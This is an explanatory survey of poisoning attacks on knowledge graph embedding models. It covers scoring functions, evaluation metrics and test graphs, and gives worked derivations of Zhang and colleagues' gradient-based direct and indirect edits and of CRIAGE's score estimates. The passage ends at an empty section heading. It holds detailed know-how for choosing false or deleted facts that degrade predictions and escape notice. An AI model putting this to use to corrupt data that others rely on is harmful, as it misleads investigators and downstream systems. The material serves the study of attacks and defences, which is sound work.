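# Adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embedding models

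## What knowledge graph embeddings are and how they are attacked

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. The nodes are entities (people, places, companies, proteins), and each labelled edge is a relation between two of them. Each fact is a triple, written (subject, relation, object). Search engines, online shops, financial firms and biomedical researchers use these graphs, which are rarely complete. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding that more than 66% of the person entries in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, lack a birthplace.

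A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model fills such gaps statistically. It learns a vector, or embedding, for every entity and relation, and combines these vectors to score any triple, including triples not in the graph. Researchers have published attacks on these models since 2019. The attacker adds or deletes a few facts before training so that the trained model makes worse predictions. New attacks are still appearing, including *LLMAtKGE* (2025), which uses large language models as the attacker.

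*Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) gives the example of a bank that keeps a graph about a customer, Karl. The graph contains triples such as (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) and (Karl, deposits, Acc), where Acc is a bank account. No triple connects Karl to another person, Joe, through the relation works_with, so that connection is unknown rather than false. An investigator who suspects money laundering can put the query (Karl, works_with, ?) to a KGE model, which performs link prediction by scoring every entity as a possible answer and ranking them all.

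If Joe ranks first, the investigator has a lead and Karl has a reason to interfere. In Bhardwaj's illustration, the attacker can either delete (Karl, deposits, Acc) or add two false triples, (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice), which link Karl to someone else. The target triple is the one whose prediction the attacker wants to change, here (Karl, works_with, Joe). The attacker never edits it directly and could not delete it, because it was not in the graph.

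### How the models score a triple

KGE models differ mainly in their scoring function, the formula that computes a triple's plausibility score from its three vectors. Four models appear repeatedly in the literature on attacks. Below, s, r and o are the vectors of the subject, relation and object.

| Model | Score | Type of vector | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖s + r − o‖ | real | additive |
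| DistMult | Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ | real | multiplicative |
| ComplEx | real part of Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ | complex | multiplicative |
| ConvE | inner product of o with the output of a small neural network that takes s and r | real | multiplicative |

TransE, the oldest of the four, was introduced by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). It treats a relation as a translation, a step from the subject's position to the object's. For example, take vectors of only two numbers (real models use a hundred or more), with s = (1, 2), r = (2, −1) and o = (3, 1). Then s + r equals o, so the distance between them is zero and the triple has the best score TransE can give. If Karl owns two accounts, both triples can reach a distance of zero only if the two accounts have the same vector, so TransE is poor at modeling relations that link one entity to many.

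DistMult multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the products. With the same numbers, the score is 1·2·3 + 2·(−1)·1 = 4. Swapping subject and object does not change the score, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. DistMult therefore gives (Karl, owns, Account) and (Account, owns, Karl) the same score, whereas the swap lowers the TransE score from 0 to about −4.5.

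ComplEx fixes the fault by using complex numbers and conjugating the object's vector (the bar over o in the table), which flips the sign of the imaginary part. With one-number vectors s = 1, r = i and o = i, the triple scores 1·i·(−i) = 1, while the reversed triple scores i·i·1 = −1.

ConvE, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, applies a neural network before the final multiplication. It reshapes the subject and relation vectors into two small grids, stacks them, and slides convolutional filters over the result, much as an image classifier does with pixels. It then flattens the output, projects it to the length of an entity vector, and takes the inner product with the object vector.

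TransE is additive because its score depends on a sum and a difference of vectors. More general additive models first transform the two entity vectors with a matrix specific to the relation. Multiplicative models, such as DistMult, multiply the relation's vector by some measure of how well the subject and object fit together. An attack derived using products may therefore not apply to TransE at all, and one that works through differences may do little against DistMult.

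### Training against corrupted triples

A knowledge graph lists only facts taken to be true, so a model trained on nothing else could simply give every triple a high score. Training therefore needs false examples, which usually come from corrupting true ones. For example, training code may replace the subject or object of (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) with another entity and treat the result as false. Some corrupted triples happen to be true, but Bhardwaj notes that the graphs are sparse enough for this to be rare, and that implementations commonly skip checking for it to save time.

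Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until true triples score higher than their corruptions. One loss function for this, introduced by Bordes and colleagues, is max(0, λ − f(t) + f(t′)), where f(t) is the score of a true triple, f(t′) is the score of a corrupted one, and λ is a margin. The loss is zero once the true triple leads by at least the margin. Binary cross-entropy instead converts each score into a probability and penalises each triple separately, according to how far that probability is from the triple's label. Cross-entropy over a softmax treats the query (s, r, ?) as a single choice among many candidate answers. The choice of loss affects gradient-based attacks because different losses have different gradients. CRIAGE, one of the early attacks, uses a formula derived for binary cross-entropy.

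Each training step updates the vectors of only a few entities and relations, those in the current triple and its corruptions. (ConvE also updates its filters and projection weights at every step, since every triple passes through them.) A triple that includes Karl changes his vector directly, while one about two other people can affect it only through a chain of other updates. Most attacks therefore look for edits in the target's neighbourhood, though definitions of that neighbourhood vary. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) counts every training triple that contains the target's subject or object, in either position. *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback* (Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert, 2020) also counts triples that share only the relation, which gives a much larger set.

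### Ranks, MRR and Hits@k

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples from training. For each one, they replace the object with every entity in the graph, score the resulting triples, and record the rank of the correct object. They then do the same for the subject. The standard "filtered" evaluation removes other known facts before ranking so that they don't count against the model. For example, if the graph already contains the fact that Karl also works with Alice, the model isn't penalized for scoring Alice above Joe.

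Two common summary metrics are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank over the test triples, and Hits@k, the share of correct answers ranked in the top k. If a model ranks three correct answers 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.533, Hits@1 is one third, and Hits@10 is 1.0.

MRR depends heavily on the top of the list. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 takes 0.5 off a triple's contribution, whereas a fall from rank 10 to rank 100 takes off only 0.09. An attack that moved every target from first place to second would halve the MRR, though anyone reading the top ten answers would still find every correct one. MRR would also be about 0.5 if half the targets stayed in first place and the rest fell far down the list. Hits@1 would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which is a good reason to read the two metrics together.

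### The test graphs

Almost all the experiments use extracts from three public sources. Freebase is an encyclopaedic graph that volunteers built, WordNet is a graph of English words and their meanings, and YAGO3 supplies mostly facts about people.

| Graph | Source | Entities | Relations | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | Freebase | 14,951 | 1,345 | films, actors, awards, sports |
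| FB15k-237 | FB15k | 14,541 | 237 | the same, without inverse relations |
| WN18 | WordNet | 40,943 | 18 | broader and narrower terms |
| WN18RR | WN18 | 40,943 | 11 | the same, without inverse relations |
| YAGO3-10 | YAGO3 | 123,182 | 37 | citizenship, gender, profession |

FB15k and WN18 were too easy because many test triples were training triples reversed, as Toutanova and Chen noticed in 2015. For example, the test set might hold (s, hyponym, o) while the training set held (o, hypernym, s). They made FB15k-237 to fix this problem in FB15k. Dettmers and colleagues later found that a simple rule-based model that did little more than reverse relations matched the best published results on both graphs. They built WN18RR to replace WN18 and advised against further use of the two originals. These inverse triples also distort attack results. If a target's inverse is in the training data,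 deleting that one triple may remove most of the evidence for the target, making the attack look stronger than it would on a graph without such pairs.

FB15k-237 is much denser than WN18RR, the other replacement. After Bhardwaj and colleagues dropped test triples with unseen entities, WN18RR had 86,835 training triples for 40,559 entities, and FB15k-237 had 272,115 for 14,505. Each triple involves two entities, so an average entity appears in about 4 training triples in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15k-237. Deleting one triple can remove about a quarter of the training triples for a typical WordNet entity, but a far smaller share for a Freebase entity.

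The models are also far from perfect without an attack. In the same paper, DistMult had an MRR of 0.48 on WN18RR and 0.34 on FB15k-237, ComplEx had 0.51 and 0.34, and TransE had 0.21 and 0.33.

### Poisoning, evasion and the usual experiment

Research on attacks against machine learning distinguishes poisoning attacks, which change the training data, from evasion attacks, which leave the trained model unchanged and alter an input at test time. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in a picture so that an image classifier misclassifies it.

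Attacks on KGE models are poisoning attacks rather than evasion attacks, because a trained model answers a query such as (Karl, works_with, ?) from its stored vectors alone. Changes made to the graph after training have no effect until someone retrains the model. Poisoned graphs can also harm other systems, such as language models that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph. *RAG Safety* (2025) studies that case and observes that most earlier work on poisoning knowledge graphs concerned embedding models.

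To test an attack, researchers usually train a model on the original graph and select target triples from the test set that it ranks well. They then use the attack to select edits, apply those edits to the training graph, and train a new model from scratch with the same settings. They measure the damage as the drop in the targets' MRR or Hits@k from the first model to the second. Bhardwaj and colleagues targeted only triples ranked first, so every model in their tables starts with an MRR of 1.00, well above its score on the full test set.

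Targets selected this way are the triples on which the first model did best. Some of them ranked first only narrowly, so a second training run may rank them differently even if nobody has tampered with anything relevant. As a control, Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted random triples from anywhere in FB15k-237, one for each of 100 targets, and DistMult's MRR on the targets fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Deleting 100 random triples out of 272,115 is very unlikely to have removed enough evidence to cause that, so most of the drop probably comes from retraining itself. On WN18RR, the same control lowered DistMult's MRR by only 0.03. An attack's damage is therefore best compared with the random control, because a drop of a third on FB15k-237 may be due to retraining alone. Lawrence and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by fixing all random seeds and using the same corrupted triples in both training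 runs.

### Five questions that define an attacker

Attack papers make different assumptions about who is attacking and with what means. The answers to five questions fix those assumptions.

1. What is the goal? A targeted attack aims at chosen triples. Usually the attacker wants to push down a fact that the model ranks highly, as Karl does, though one could also want to push up a falsehood. An untargeted attack aims at the model's accuracy on facts unknown to the attacker.

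2. What does the attacker know about the model? A white-box attacker knows its design and can read its learned embeddings or gradients. A black-box attacker cannot read the parameters; some can still query the model for scores, while others see only the graph. Bhardwaj defends the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from computer security, according to which a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. On this view a white-box test measures the worst case.

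3. Which edits are possible? The attacker may be able to delete true triples, add false ones, or both. New entities are normally out of bounds, since a model of this type has vectors only for the entities it met in training. So is any direct change to the vectors.

4. How many edits may the attacker make? This number is the budget, and it can apply to each target or to the whole graph. Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed a single edit per target, within the target's neighbourhood.

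5. Must the edits escape notice? Many papers ignore the question and measure damage alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to an exception from 2021, by Banerjee and colleagues, who designed their attack to lower the risk of exposure.

The answers change how hard the attacker's task is, so two attacks with different answers are not directly comparable, even if both lower MRR on the same graph.

### Why an attacker cannot simply try every edit

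Formally, the attacker looks for the edited graph G′ that maximises some measure of damage A(G′, θ̂), where θ̂ are the parameters a model learns by training on G′. Finding the exact answer is difficult because θ̂ changes with every candidate graph, so the attacker would have to train a model in full on each one.

In a footnote, Lawrence and colleagues estimate that explaining one prediction on FB15k-237 by leaving out each training triple in turn and retraining would take over two months. But the dataset has about 270,000 training triples, and one training run took about 15 minutes on a single graphics card, so retraining for every triple would take about 7.7 years. An average test triple in their experiments shares an entity or the relation with about 5,500 training triples. Retraining without each of those alone would take some 57 days, which is closer to their estimate. Either way, the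 method is too slow for an attacker with a hundred targets.

Additions are harder to search than deletions because the attacker can add any triple but can delete only those already in the graph. With Karl fixed as the subject, a graph the size of FB15k-237 allows about 3.4 million combinations of relation and object. Testing each one by retraining at 15 minutes a run would take nearly a century.

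Attacks on simpler graphs can use a gradient method that does not carry over to knowledge graphs. Many graph neural networks compute directly on the adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes are connected, so an attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to that table to find which connections matter most. A KGE model instead looks up its vectors by entity and relation, and there is no straightforward derivative through a lookup. The equivalent table for a knowledge graph would also need a cell for every combination of subject, relation and object, or about 50 billion cells for FB15k-237.

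The attacker still has to estimate the effect of an edit without retraining the model. For deletions, the estimate is usually an influence score φ(z, x), which approximates how much the prediction for target z would change if training triple x were removed and the model retrained. The attacker computes this score for each triple in the neighbourhood and deletes the one with the highest value. For additions, the attacker must also narrow the millions of candidates to a number small enough to score.

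## Pushing an entity's embedding along the gradient: Zhang and colleagues, 2019

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, avoided retraining by splitting the attacker's problem in two. They first worked out how one entity's vector would have to move to lower the target's score. Then they looked for the edits most likely to move it that way.

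Zhang and colleagues described their work as the first study of how vulnerable KGE models are to attack. Attacks on other kinds of graph already existed, but those assumed a single type of node or edge, and some applied only to embedding methods that reduce to matrix factorisation. Zhang and colleagues also worried about open data. Freebase, for example, took contributions from individual users, so an attacker could plant facts there and bias a recommendation system that relies on the embeddings.

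The attack is targeted, with a budget of M edits for each target. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack could raise a target's score as well as lower it, but their experiments only cover lowering.

A triple's score depends on three vectors, and the attack tries to move only an entity's. Relation vectors are harder to shift because a relation usually appears in many more triples than an entity does, so a few edits affect a much smaller share of its triples. The training set of WN18 has 141,442 triples and that of FB15k has 483,142, according to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020). On average, that is about 7,900 triples per relation and 7 per entity in WN18, and about 360 per relation and 65 per entity in FB15k.

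### The direct attack

The direct attack edits facts about one of the target's own entities. Zhang and colleagues explain it for the subject, whose vector is s. The score f(s, r, o) falls fastest when s moves against its gradient, so the desired shift is

Δs = −ε · ∂f(s, r, o)/∂s

where ε is a step size that the attacker chooses. The attacker then has to find edits that make training end up nearer to s + Δs.

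For deletions, the candidates are the training triples (s, rᵢ, oᵢ) that have the same subject as the target. Each one gets a benefit score:

η⁻ = f(s, rᵢ, oᵢ) − λ₁ · f(s + Δs, rᵢ, oᵢ)

The first term is large when the model finds the candidate plausible, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the triple strongly influenced the subject's vector. The second term lowers the benefit of candidates that would still be plausible after the shift, since those triples help keep the vector where the attacker wants it. The weight λ₁ balances the two terms. The attacker deletes the M candidates with the highest benefit.

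The arithmetic is easiest to follow in DistMult, although Zhang and colleagues did not attack that model. The DistMult score is the dot product of the subject vector s and r∘o, the relation and object vectors multiplied position by position. Its gradient with respect to s is therefore r∘o.

Suppose the target has s = (1, 2) and r∘o = (2, 0.5), so its score is 3. With a step of 0.4, the desired shift is −0.4 · (2, 0.5) = (−0.8, −0.2), which would move the subject to (0.2, 1.8) and lower the target's score to 1.3. The attacker can delete one of two triples, A or B, and sets λ₁ to 1.

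| Triple | r∘o | Score at (1, 2) | Score at (0.2, 1.8) | Benefit of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (2, 0.5) | 3.00 | 1.30 | |
| A | (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | (0, 1.2) | 2.40 | 2.16 | 0.24 |

The attacker should delete A, even though B has the higher score. Both A and the target depend mainly on the subject's first number, so training that raises A's score also raises the target's. B depends entirely on the second number, which contributes little to the target's score.

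The same result follows in general for any model whose score is linear in the subject's vector, such as DistMult or ComplEx. Let g_z be the gradient of the target's score with respect to s, and g_x the gradient of the candidate's. With λ₁ = 1,

η⁻ = s·g_x − (s − ε g_z)·g_x = ε (g_z·g_x)

The benefit is the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. For A this is 0.4 · (2 · 1.5 + 0.5 · 0) = 1.2, and for B it is 0.4 · (2 · 0 + 0.5 · 1.2) = 0.24, as in the table. The step size multiplies every benefit equally, so it doesn't affect which triple has the largest benefit.

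If the weight λ₁ is below about 0.48 in this example, B overtakes A, because the candidate's current score then dominates the formula. Zhang and colleagues give no values for the weights or the step size, so anyone repeating the attack has to guess them, and the guess can change which triples the attack deletes.

In TransE, the score is a distance and is not linear in s. A triple fits best when its subject lies at the point o − r. The desired shift moves the subject directly away from the target's point, and with λ₁ = 1 the benefit of deleting a candidate is how much this shift would increase the candidate's own distance. The best deletions are therefore triples whose points lie in the same direction from the subject as the target's point. With the usual Euclidean distance, no candidate's benefit can exceed the step size, whereas in DistMult a triple can get a large benefit just because its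 vectors are large.

Additions use the mirror image of the deletion formula:

η⁺ = λ₂ · f(s + Δs, rⱼ, oⱼ) − λ₃ · f(s, rⱼ, oⱼ)

A good false triple has a low score at the subject's current position and a higher one at the position the attacker wants, so training on it should move the subject's vector toward that position. In the DistMult example, a false triple with r∘o = (−1, 0.5) scores 0 before the shift and 0.7 after it, which gives a benefit of 0.7 when both weights are 1.

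Each target has about 20 million possible additions in FB15k and 737,000 in WN18, so Zhang and colleagues scored only a sample of them. They do not report the sample size.

All these scores are rough estimates, because they come from the original model's vectors and treat the other vectors in each candidate as fixed, although retraining will move those too. The attack also scores each edit separately and takes the top M, so it may use its budget on several triples that have the same effect. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) notes more broadly that the discrete and complex structure of a knowledge graph makes the search space hard to navigate with straightforward optimisation. A gradient can give the ideal direction for a vector, but there may be no triple that moves it that way.

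### The indirect attack

An investigator who doubts the model's answer about Karl could check every recorded fact about Karl and Joe and might find the direct edits. The indirect attack leaves Karl's facts unchanged. It edits facts about a proxy, an entity K hops away from Karl in the graph, and relies on training to carry the effect back to him.

Say the proxy is Karl's account, Acc, which is one hop away through (Karl, deposits, Acc). The attacker adds a false triple about Acc and another person. Retraining moves Acc's vector, and because their shared triple is still in the graph, Karl's vector moves as well.

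To choose the edit, the attacker works outwards from the target. The desired shift Δs for Karl is the same as in the direct attack. For his neighbour on the path, with vector n and connecting relation r₁, the attacker looks for the shift Δn of length ε that maximises

f(s + Δs, r₁, n + Δn) − f(s, r₁, n + Δn)

The neighbour should move so that the connecting triple scores as much higher as possible with Karl's new position than with his old one. In DistMult the best Δn points in the direction of Δs∘r₁. If Δs is (−0.8, −0.2) and r₁ is (1, −1), the neighbour's first number should fall and its second should rise. The attacker repeats this step along the path to the proxy, then scores deletions and additions there with η⁻ and η⁺, using the proxy's vector and its desired shift.

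The effect weakens along the way. An entity's vector is a compromise among all the triples that include the entity, so one neighbour has little pull on an entity with hundreds of others. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty for this:

ψ = η − λ · log( (1/K) Σ |D| + max |D| )

Here η is the benefit at the proxy, and |D| is the number of training triples that involve an entity on the path. The sum penalises paths whose entities have many triples in total. The maximum adds a penalty for the most connected entity, because one such entity can block a path even if the rest of it is sparse. A path through Country_K, where thousands of people may live, would get a heavier penalty than one through Acc. In practice, Zhang and colleagues first used the penalty to pick the best paths, then scored edits only for the proxies at the ends of those paths.

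Their experiments cannot show whether the penalty works, because they set K to 1. The printed formula sums over entities from 1 to K − 1, so it has no terms. Even if the sum was meant to run to K, it would count only the target's own entity, which gives the same number for every path.

Zhang and colleagues argue that indirect edits are harder to detect for two reasons. A defender would have to check the facts of every entity within some number of hops, and the work grows exponentially with that number. A defender who did find a false fact would still not know which prediction it was meant to change.

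The second argument holds at any distance, but the first is weak at the one hop Zhang and colleagues tested. Going by the averages, an entity's direct neighbours have roughly 50 facts between them in WN18, which a person could go through in an afternoon, and 4,000 in FB15k, though well-connected neighbours would raise both figures. Zhang and colleagues did not test any detection method. Banerjee and colleagues later designed an attack specifically to keep the risk of exposure low.

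### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues attacked three models, TransE, TransR and RESCAL, all with 50-dimensional vectors. TransE and TransR are both additive, but TransR first projects both entities into a space specific to the relation. RESCAL is multiplicative and gives each relation a full matrix. DistMult is the special case of RESCAL in which that matrix is diagonal. RESCAL's score is linear in the subject's vector, so the dot-product formula applies to it exactly.

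They drew 100 random test triples from FB15k and 100 from WN18 as targets, and made the edits for all the targets at once. As a control they made the same number of edits of the same kind, chosen at random. The budgets differed a good deal:

| Attack | Edits per target, FB15k | Edits per target, WN18 | Seconds to choose edits for one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 4 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Direct addition | 8 | 6 | 3.36 |
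| Indirect deletion | 20 | 5 | 1.22 |
| Indirect addition | 60 | 20 | 14.04 |

The times are averages on a laptop with 4 GB of memory, so computing power is no obstacle to this attack.

Zhang and colleagues call the direct budgets low enough to go unnoticed, and 100 deletions remove only 0.07% of WN18's training triples. The indirect additions are much larger, totaling 6,000 false triples in FB15k across 100 targets, or about 1.2% of the training set. Each indirect edit is harder to trace, but the attack makes many more of them.

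The next table gives the targets' MRR after each attack, with the result of random edits in brackets.

| Graph and model | No edits | Direct deletion | Direct addition | Indirect deletion | Indirect addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.24 (0.24) | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.25) |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.18 (0.25) | 0.21 (0.23) | 0.21 (0.25) | 0.22 (0.25) |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.13 (0.19) | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.16 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.19) |
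| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.11 (0.36) | 0.21 (0.30) | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.32 (0.42) |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.11 (0.43) | 0.22 (0.41) | 0.41 (0.45) | 0.34 (0.40) |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.02 (0.40) | 0.30 (0.44) | 0.38 (0.42) | 0.39 (0.41) |

Direct deletion on WN18 is by far the strongest result. A single deletion per target cuts RESCAL's MRR from 0.41 to 0.02 and TransE's from 0.39 to 0.11, while a random deletion has little effect. RESCAL's Hits@10 falls from 0.72 to 0.05, so nearly all the correct answers rank outside the top ten after the attack.

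On FB15k the same attack makes four deletions per target and has much less effect, lowering the MRR by 0.06 or 0.07. Additions are weaker still. Against TransE on FB15k, eight chosen additions leave the MRR at 0.24, the same as eight random ones, although Hits@10 is somewhat lower with the chosen ones (0.42 against 0.46). On WN18, where the attack adds six false facts to an entity that has only about seven true ones, chosen additions do more damage than random ones, but random additions also produce half of TransE's fall in MRR from 0.39 to 0.21.

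The indirect attacks have small effects, and each figure comes from a single run, without error bars. On WN18, random edits changed the MRR by between −0.09 and +0.05, about as much as most of the indirect attacks did. Still, the indirect attack left a lower MRR than random edits in all twelve comparisons, which would be surprising if it did nothing, so its small effect is probably real.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many edits the direct attacks could make against TransE on WN18. More edits did more damage, but each added less than the one before. The researchers attributed this to the attack making its most damaging edits first.

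### Why WN18 suffers so much more

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the graphs to density. One deletion removes about a seventh of an average entity's training triples in WN18, while four deletions remove only about a sixteenth in FB15k.

Reversed triples may also contribute. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports that 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples in WN18 have their reverse in the training set, so an attack that deleted the reverse of each target could well produce a collapse like RESCAL's.

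It is unclear whether the attack could do this. The formal definition allows only triples with the attacked entity as subject, so if s is attacked, it excludes the reverse of (s, r, o), which has s as its object. But elsewhere Zhang and colleagues write of deleting facts that "directly involve" the entity, which would include the reverse. The reverse would also be a candidate if the attacker shifted the target's object instead of its subject. The original code would show which triples the attack considers, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found no public version and had to write their own.

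FB15k offers some evidence against this explanation. About 70% of its test triples also have a reverse in the training set, yet four deletions per target did only modest damage. However, when Bhardwaj and colleagues re-tested direct deletion on graphs without inverse relations, they found it effective against TransE but not against multiplicative models, the family that includes RESCAL. The near-total collapse of RESCAL may therefore depend on something specific to WN18.

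A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) ran the attack against ComplEx on FB15k-237, making one deletion for each of 50 targets that the model had ranked first. The MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.89, and 80% of the targets stayed in first place. They report no random control, so some of the drop may come from retraining.

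They also criticise the use of MRR on targets that start from different ranks, as in the 2019 experiment, because a moderate drop could mean either a slip from first place to second or a fall from second to last. This ambiguity matters little for RESCAL on WN18, where Hits@10 also collapses, but it makes the small changes on FB15k hard to interpret.

Retraining alone should not push random targets down on average, which is an advantage over targets that all start in first place. In this experiment, random deletions left the MRR within 0.03 of its original value for every model, so most of the damage from direct deletion comes from the choice of triples.

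### What the attacker needs

This is a white-box attack because it uses the model's scoring function and learned vectors to compute the gradient and score the candidates. Those vectors must come from a model trained on the graph before the edits.

The attacker must know the target fact in advance, even though it is absent from the graph. This is plausible for Karl, who knows that he works with Joe, but less plausible for someone who wants to spoil whatever new facts the model might predict.

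Finally, the attacker needs to be able to change facts about the right entities. The direct attack requires edits to the target entity's own facts. On an open graph, these edits may be easy to make but just as easy for others to see. The indirect attack instead requires access to facts about the target's neighbours, and usually to more of them. Neither version checks whether a false triple makes sense. The formula for additions covers every combination of relation and object, so it could well produce a triple in which Karl has a capital city.

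## Estimating the retrained model's score: CRIAGE, 2019

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) introduced CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits) in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*. For each candidate edit, CRIAGE estimates where an entity's vector would settle after retraining and computes the target's new score from that estimate. The attacker makes the edit with the largest estimated drop in score. Zhang and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first deciding where the vector should go and then looking for edits likely to push it there. Both groups, in the same year, described their work as the first on attacking link prediction.

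CRIAGE uses deletions mainly to explain a prediction, by finding the training fact it depends on most. For example, when a model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante Bavaria, CRIAGE picks out the recorded fact about Violante's father. It uses additions to test how easily a false fact can mislead the model. The 2019 experiments measured an attack's effect on MRR and Hits@1 only for additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues later measured the damage from deletions.

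The attacker makes one edit per target, and the edited triple must have the same object as the target. If the target is (Karl, works_with, Joe), the attacker can delete a fact such as (Alice, works_with, Joe) or add any false triple whose object is Joe, but cannot delete (Karl, deposits, Acc), which shares only the target's subject. The formulas in Zhang and colleagues' paper instead cover triples that share the target's subject, so the two attacks, as published, have almost no candidate edits in common.

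### From an added triple to a new score

CRIAGE applies to models, such as DistMult and ConvE, whose score is an inner product with the object's vector. The model computes a vector v from the target's subject and relation (in DistMult, v = s∘r), so the target's score is v·o. It computes w in the same way from the added triple's subject and relation.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues simplify the problem mainly by treating v as fixed, because an added triple about Joe affects Karl's vector only indirectly. The change in the target's score is then v·(o* − o), where o* is Joe's vector after retraining. The remaining problem is to estimate o* without retraining.

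1. Training on the original graph stops where the loss L is lowest, so the gradient of L with respect to o is zero there.

2. The added triple has the score w·o. The model converts this into a probability p = σ(w·o), where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under binary cross-entropy the triple adds −log p to the loss, and the gradient of that term is −(1 − p)w. (The loss as printed in the paper lacks its minus sign, but the gradient is correct.)

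3. After retraining, the gradient of the new loss must be zero at o*. A first-order Taylor expansion around the old vector gives

0 ≈ −(1 − p)w + [H + p(1 − p)wwᵀ](o* − o)

Here H is the Hessian of the original loss with respect to o, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how steeply the loss rises as o moves away from its optimum. The term p(1 − p)wwᵀ is the added triple's contribution to that steepness.

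4. Solving for the shift gives

o* − o ≈ (1 − p)[H + p(1 − p)wwᵀ]⁻¹w

and multiplying by v gives the change in the target's score.

If the model already gives a triple a high score, p is near 1 and adding the triple changes little. If many facts constrain Joe's vector, H is large and the vector barely moves. To lower the target's score, the shift must point away from v, so the attacker wants a w that is roughly opposite to v once H is taken into account.

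Let each vector be a single number, with v = 2, w = −1.5 and o = 1, and let H = 2. The target's score is 2. The added triple scores −1.5, so p is 0.182 and 1 − p is 0.818. It adds 0.182 · 0.818 · 2.25 = 0.336 to the steepness. The shift is 0.818 · (−1.5) / 2.336 = −0.525, which lowers the target's score by 1.05, from 2 to 0.95.

If the rest of the loss is exactly quadratic, solving numerically for the true optimum gives a change of −1.02, so the estimate is about 3% too large.

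Another source of error in a real model is that retraining also moves the vectors of the added triple's subject and relation. If the subject has few other facts, its vector can move a long way to fit the false triple. The object's vector then has to move less, so the formula probably overstates the damage in such cases.

The saving comes from the size of H, which is a 200 × 200 matrix for one entity when the vectors have 200 dimensions. Influence functions, the general method covered in the next section, use a Hessian over all the model's parameters, which has about 2.9 million rows and columns for a graph the size of FB15k-237.

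### Deletions, and a sign that looks wrong

For deletions, the original loss already includes the triple, and removing it takes its term away. The gradient therefore changes by +(1 − p)w, and the triple's contribution to the steepness has to come out of H:

0 ≈ (1 − p)w + [H − p(1 − p)wwᵀ](o* − o)

o* − o ≈ −(1 − p)[H − p(1 − p)wwᵀ]⁻¹w

The paper prints this formula with a plus sign inside the brackets, apparently carried over from the addition case. The plus sign counts the deleted triple's steepness twice instead of removing it. A conference poster by Pezeshkpour and colleagues gives the general rule behind both cases, that the new vector equals the old one minus the inverse Hessian times the change in the gradient. With the Hessian of the loss after the edit, this rule also gives a minus sign inside the brackets.

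Suppose the graph contains a triple with w = 1.5, with v, o and H as before. If the attacker deletes this triple, the corrected formula gives a score change of −0.33, while the printed one gives −0.23.

The plus sign changes the size of a predicted drop but never turns it into a rise. Both formulas divide −(1 − p) v·H⁻¹w, the corrected one by 1 − c and the printed one by 1 + c, where c = p(1 − p) wᵀH⁻¹w is the triple's share of the steepness. If an object has hundreds of facts, c is usually tiny and the sign hardly matters. But c can be large for an object with only a few facts, and the printed formula then underestimates the effect of deleting the triples on which the vector depends most, which could lead an attacker to delete the wrong one.

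### Turning a vector back into a triple

The attacker can score every candidate deletion with the formula, but in YAGO3-10 each target has about 4.5 million possible additions.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoid going through the list by treating w as a free vector. They use gradient ascent to find the w that maximizes the estimated drop in the target's score. Because the result is a vector rather than a triple, they train a second network, a decoder, to convert it into a subject and a relation.

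The decoder is the second half of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The first half computes the joint vector of a subject and relation exactly as the attacked model does, with the trained embeddings held fixed. The decoder learns to recover the pair from that vector. For DistMult, it has one shared linear layer, followed by separate linear layers for the subject and the relation. For ConvE, a deconvolutional layer comes before these.

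On pairs from the WN18 test set, the decoder recovered both the subject and the relation 89.5% of the time for DistMult and 94.2% for ConvE. On YAGO3-10, the rates were 96.4% and 98.0%.

Those tests used vectors that came from real pairs, but gradient ascent can end at a vector that no pair produces. The decoder still returns a pair, and its accuracy on real pairs is weak evidence of how well that pair substitutes for the vector.

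The search also has no natural stopping point, because longer vectors keep giving larger estimates. In the one-number example, lengthening w from −1.5 to −6 raises the estimated drop from 1.05 to 5.73, but the true drop at w = −6, again with a quadratic loss, is only about 2.2. The first-order approximation therefore becomes less reliable as the vector gets longer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not mention a limit on the vector's length, though they tuned the search's learning rate, which would restrain the length if the number of steps were fixed.

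An attacker could reduce both problems by decoding several vectors and scoring the resulting triples with the formula before choosing one.

### How well the estimates match retraining

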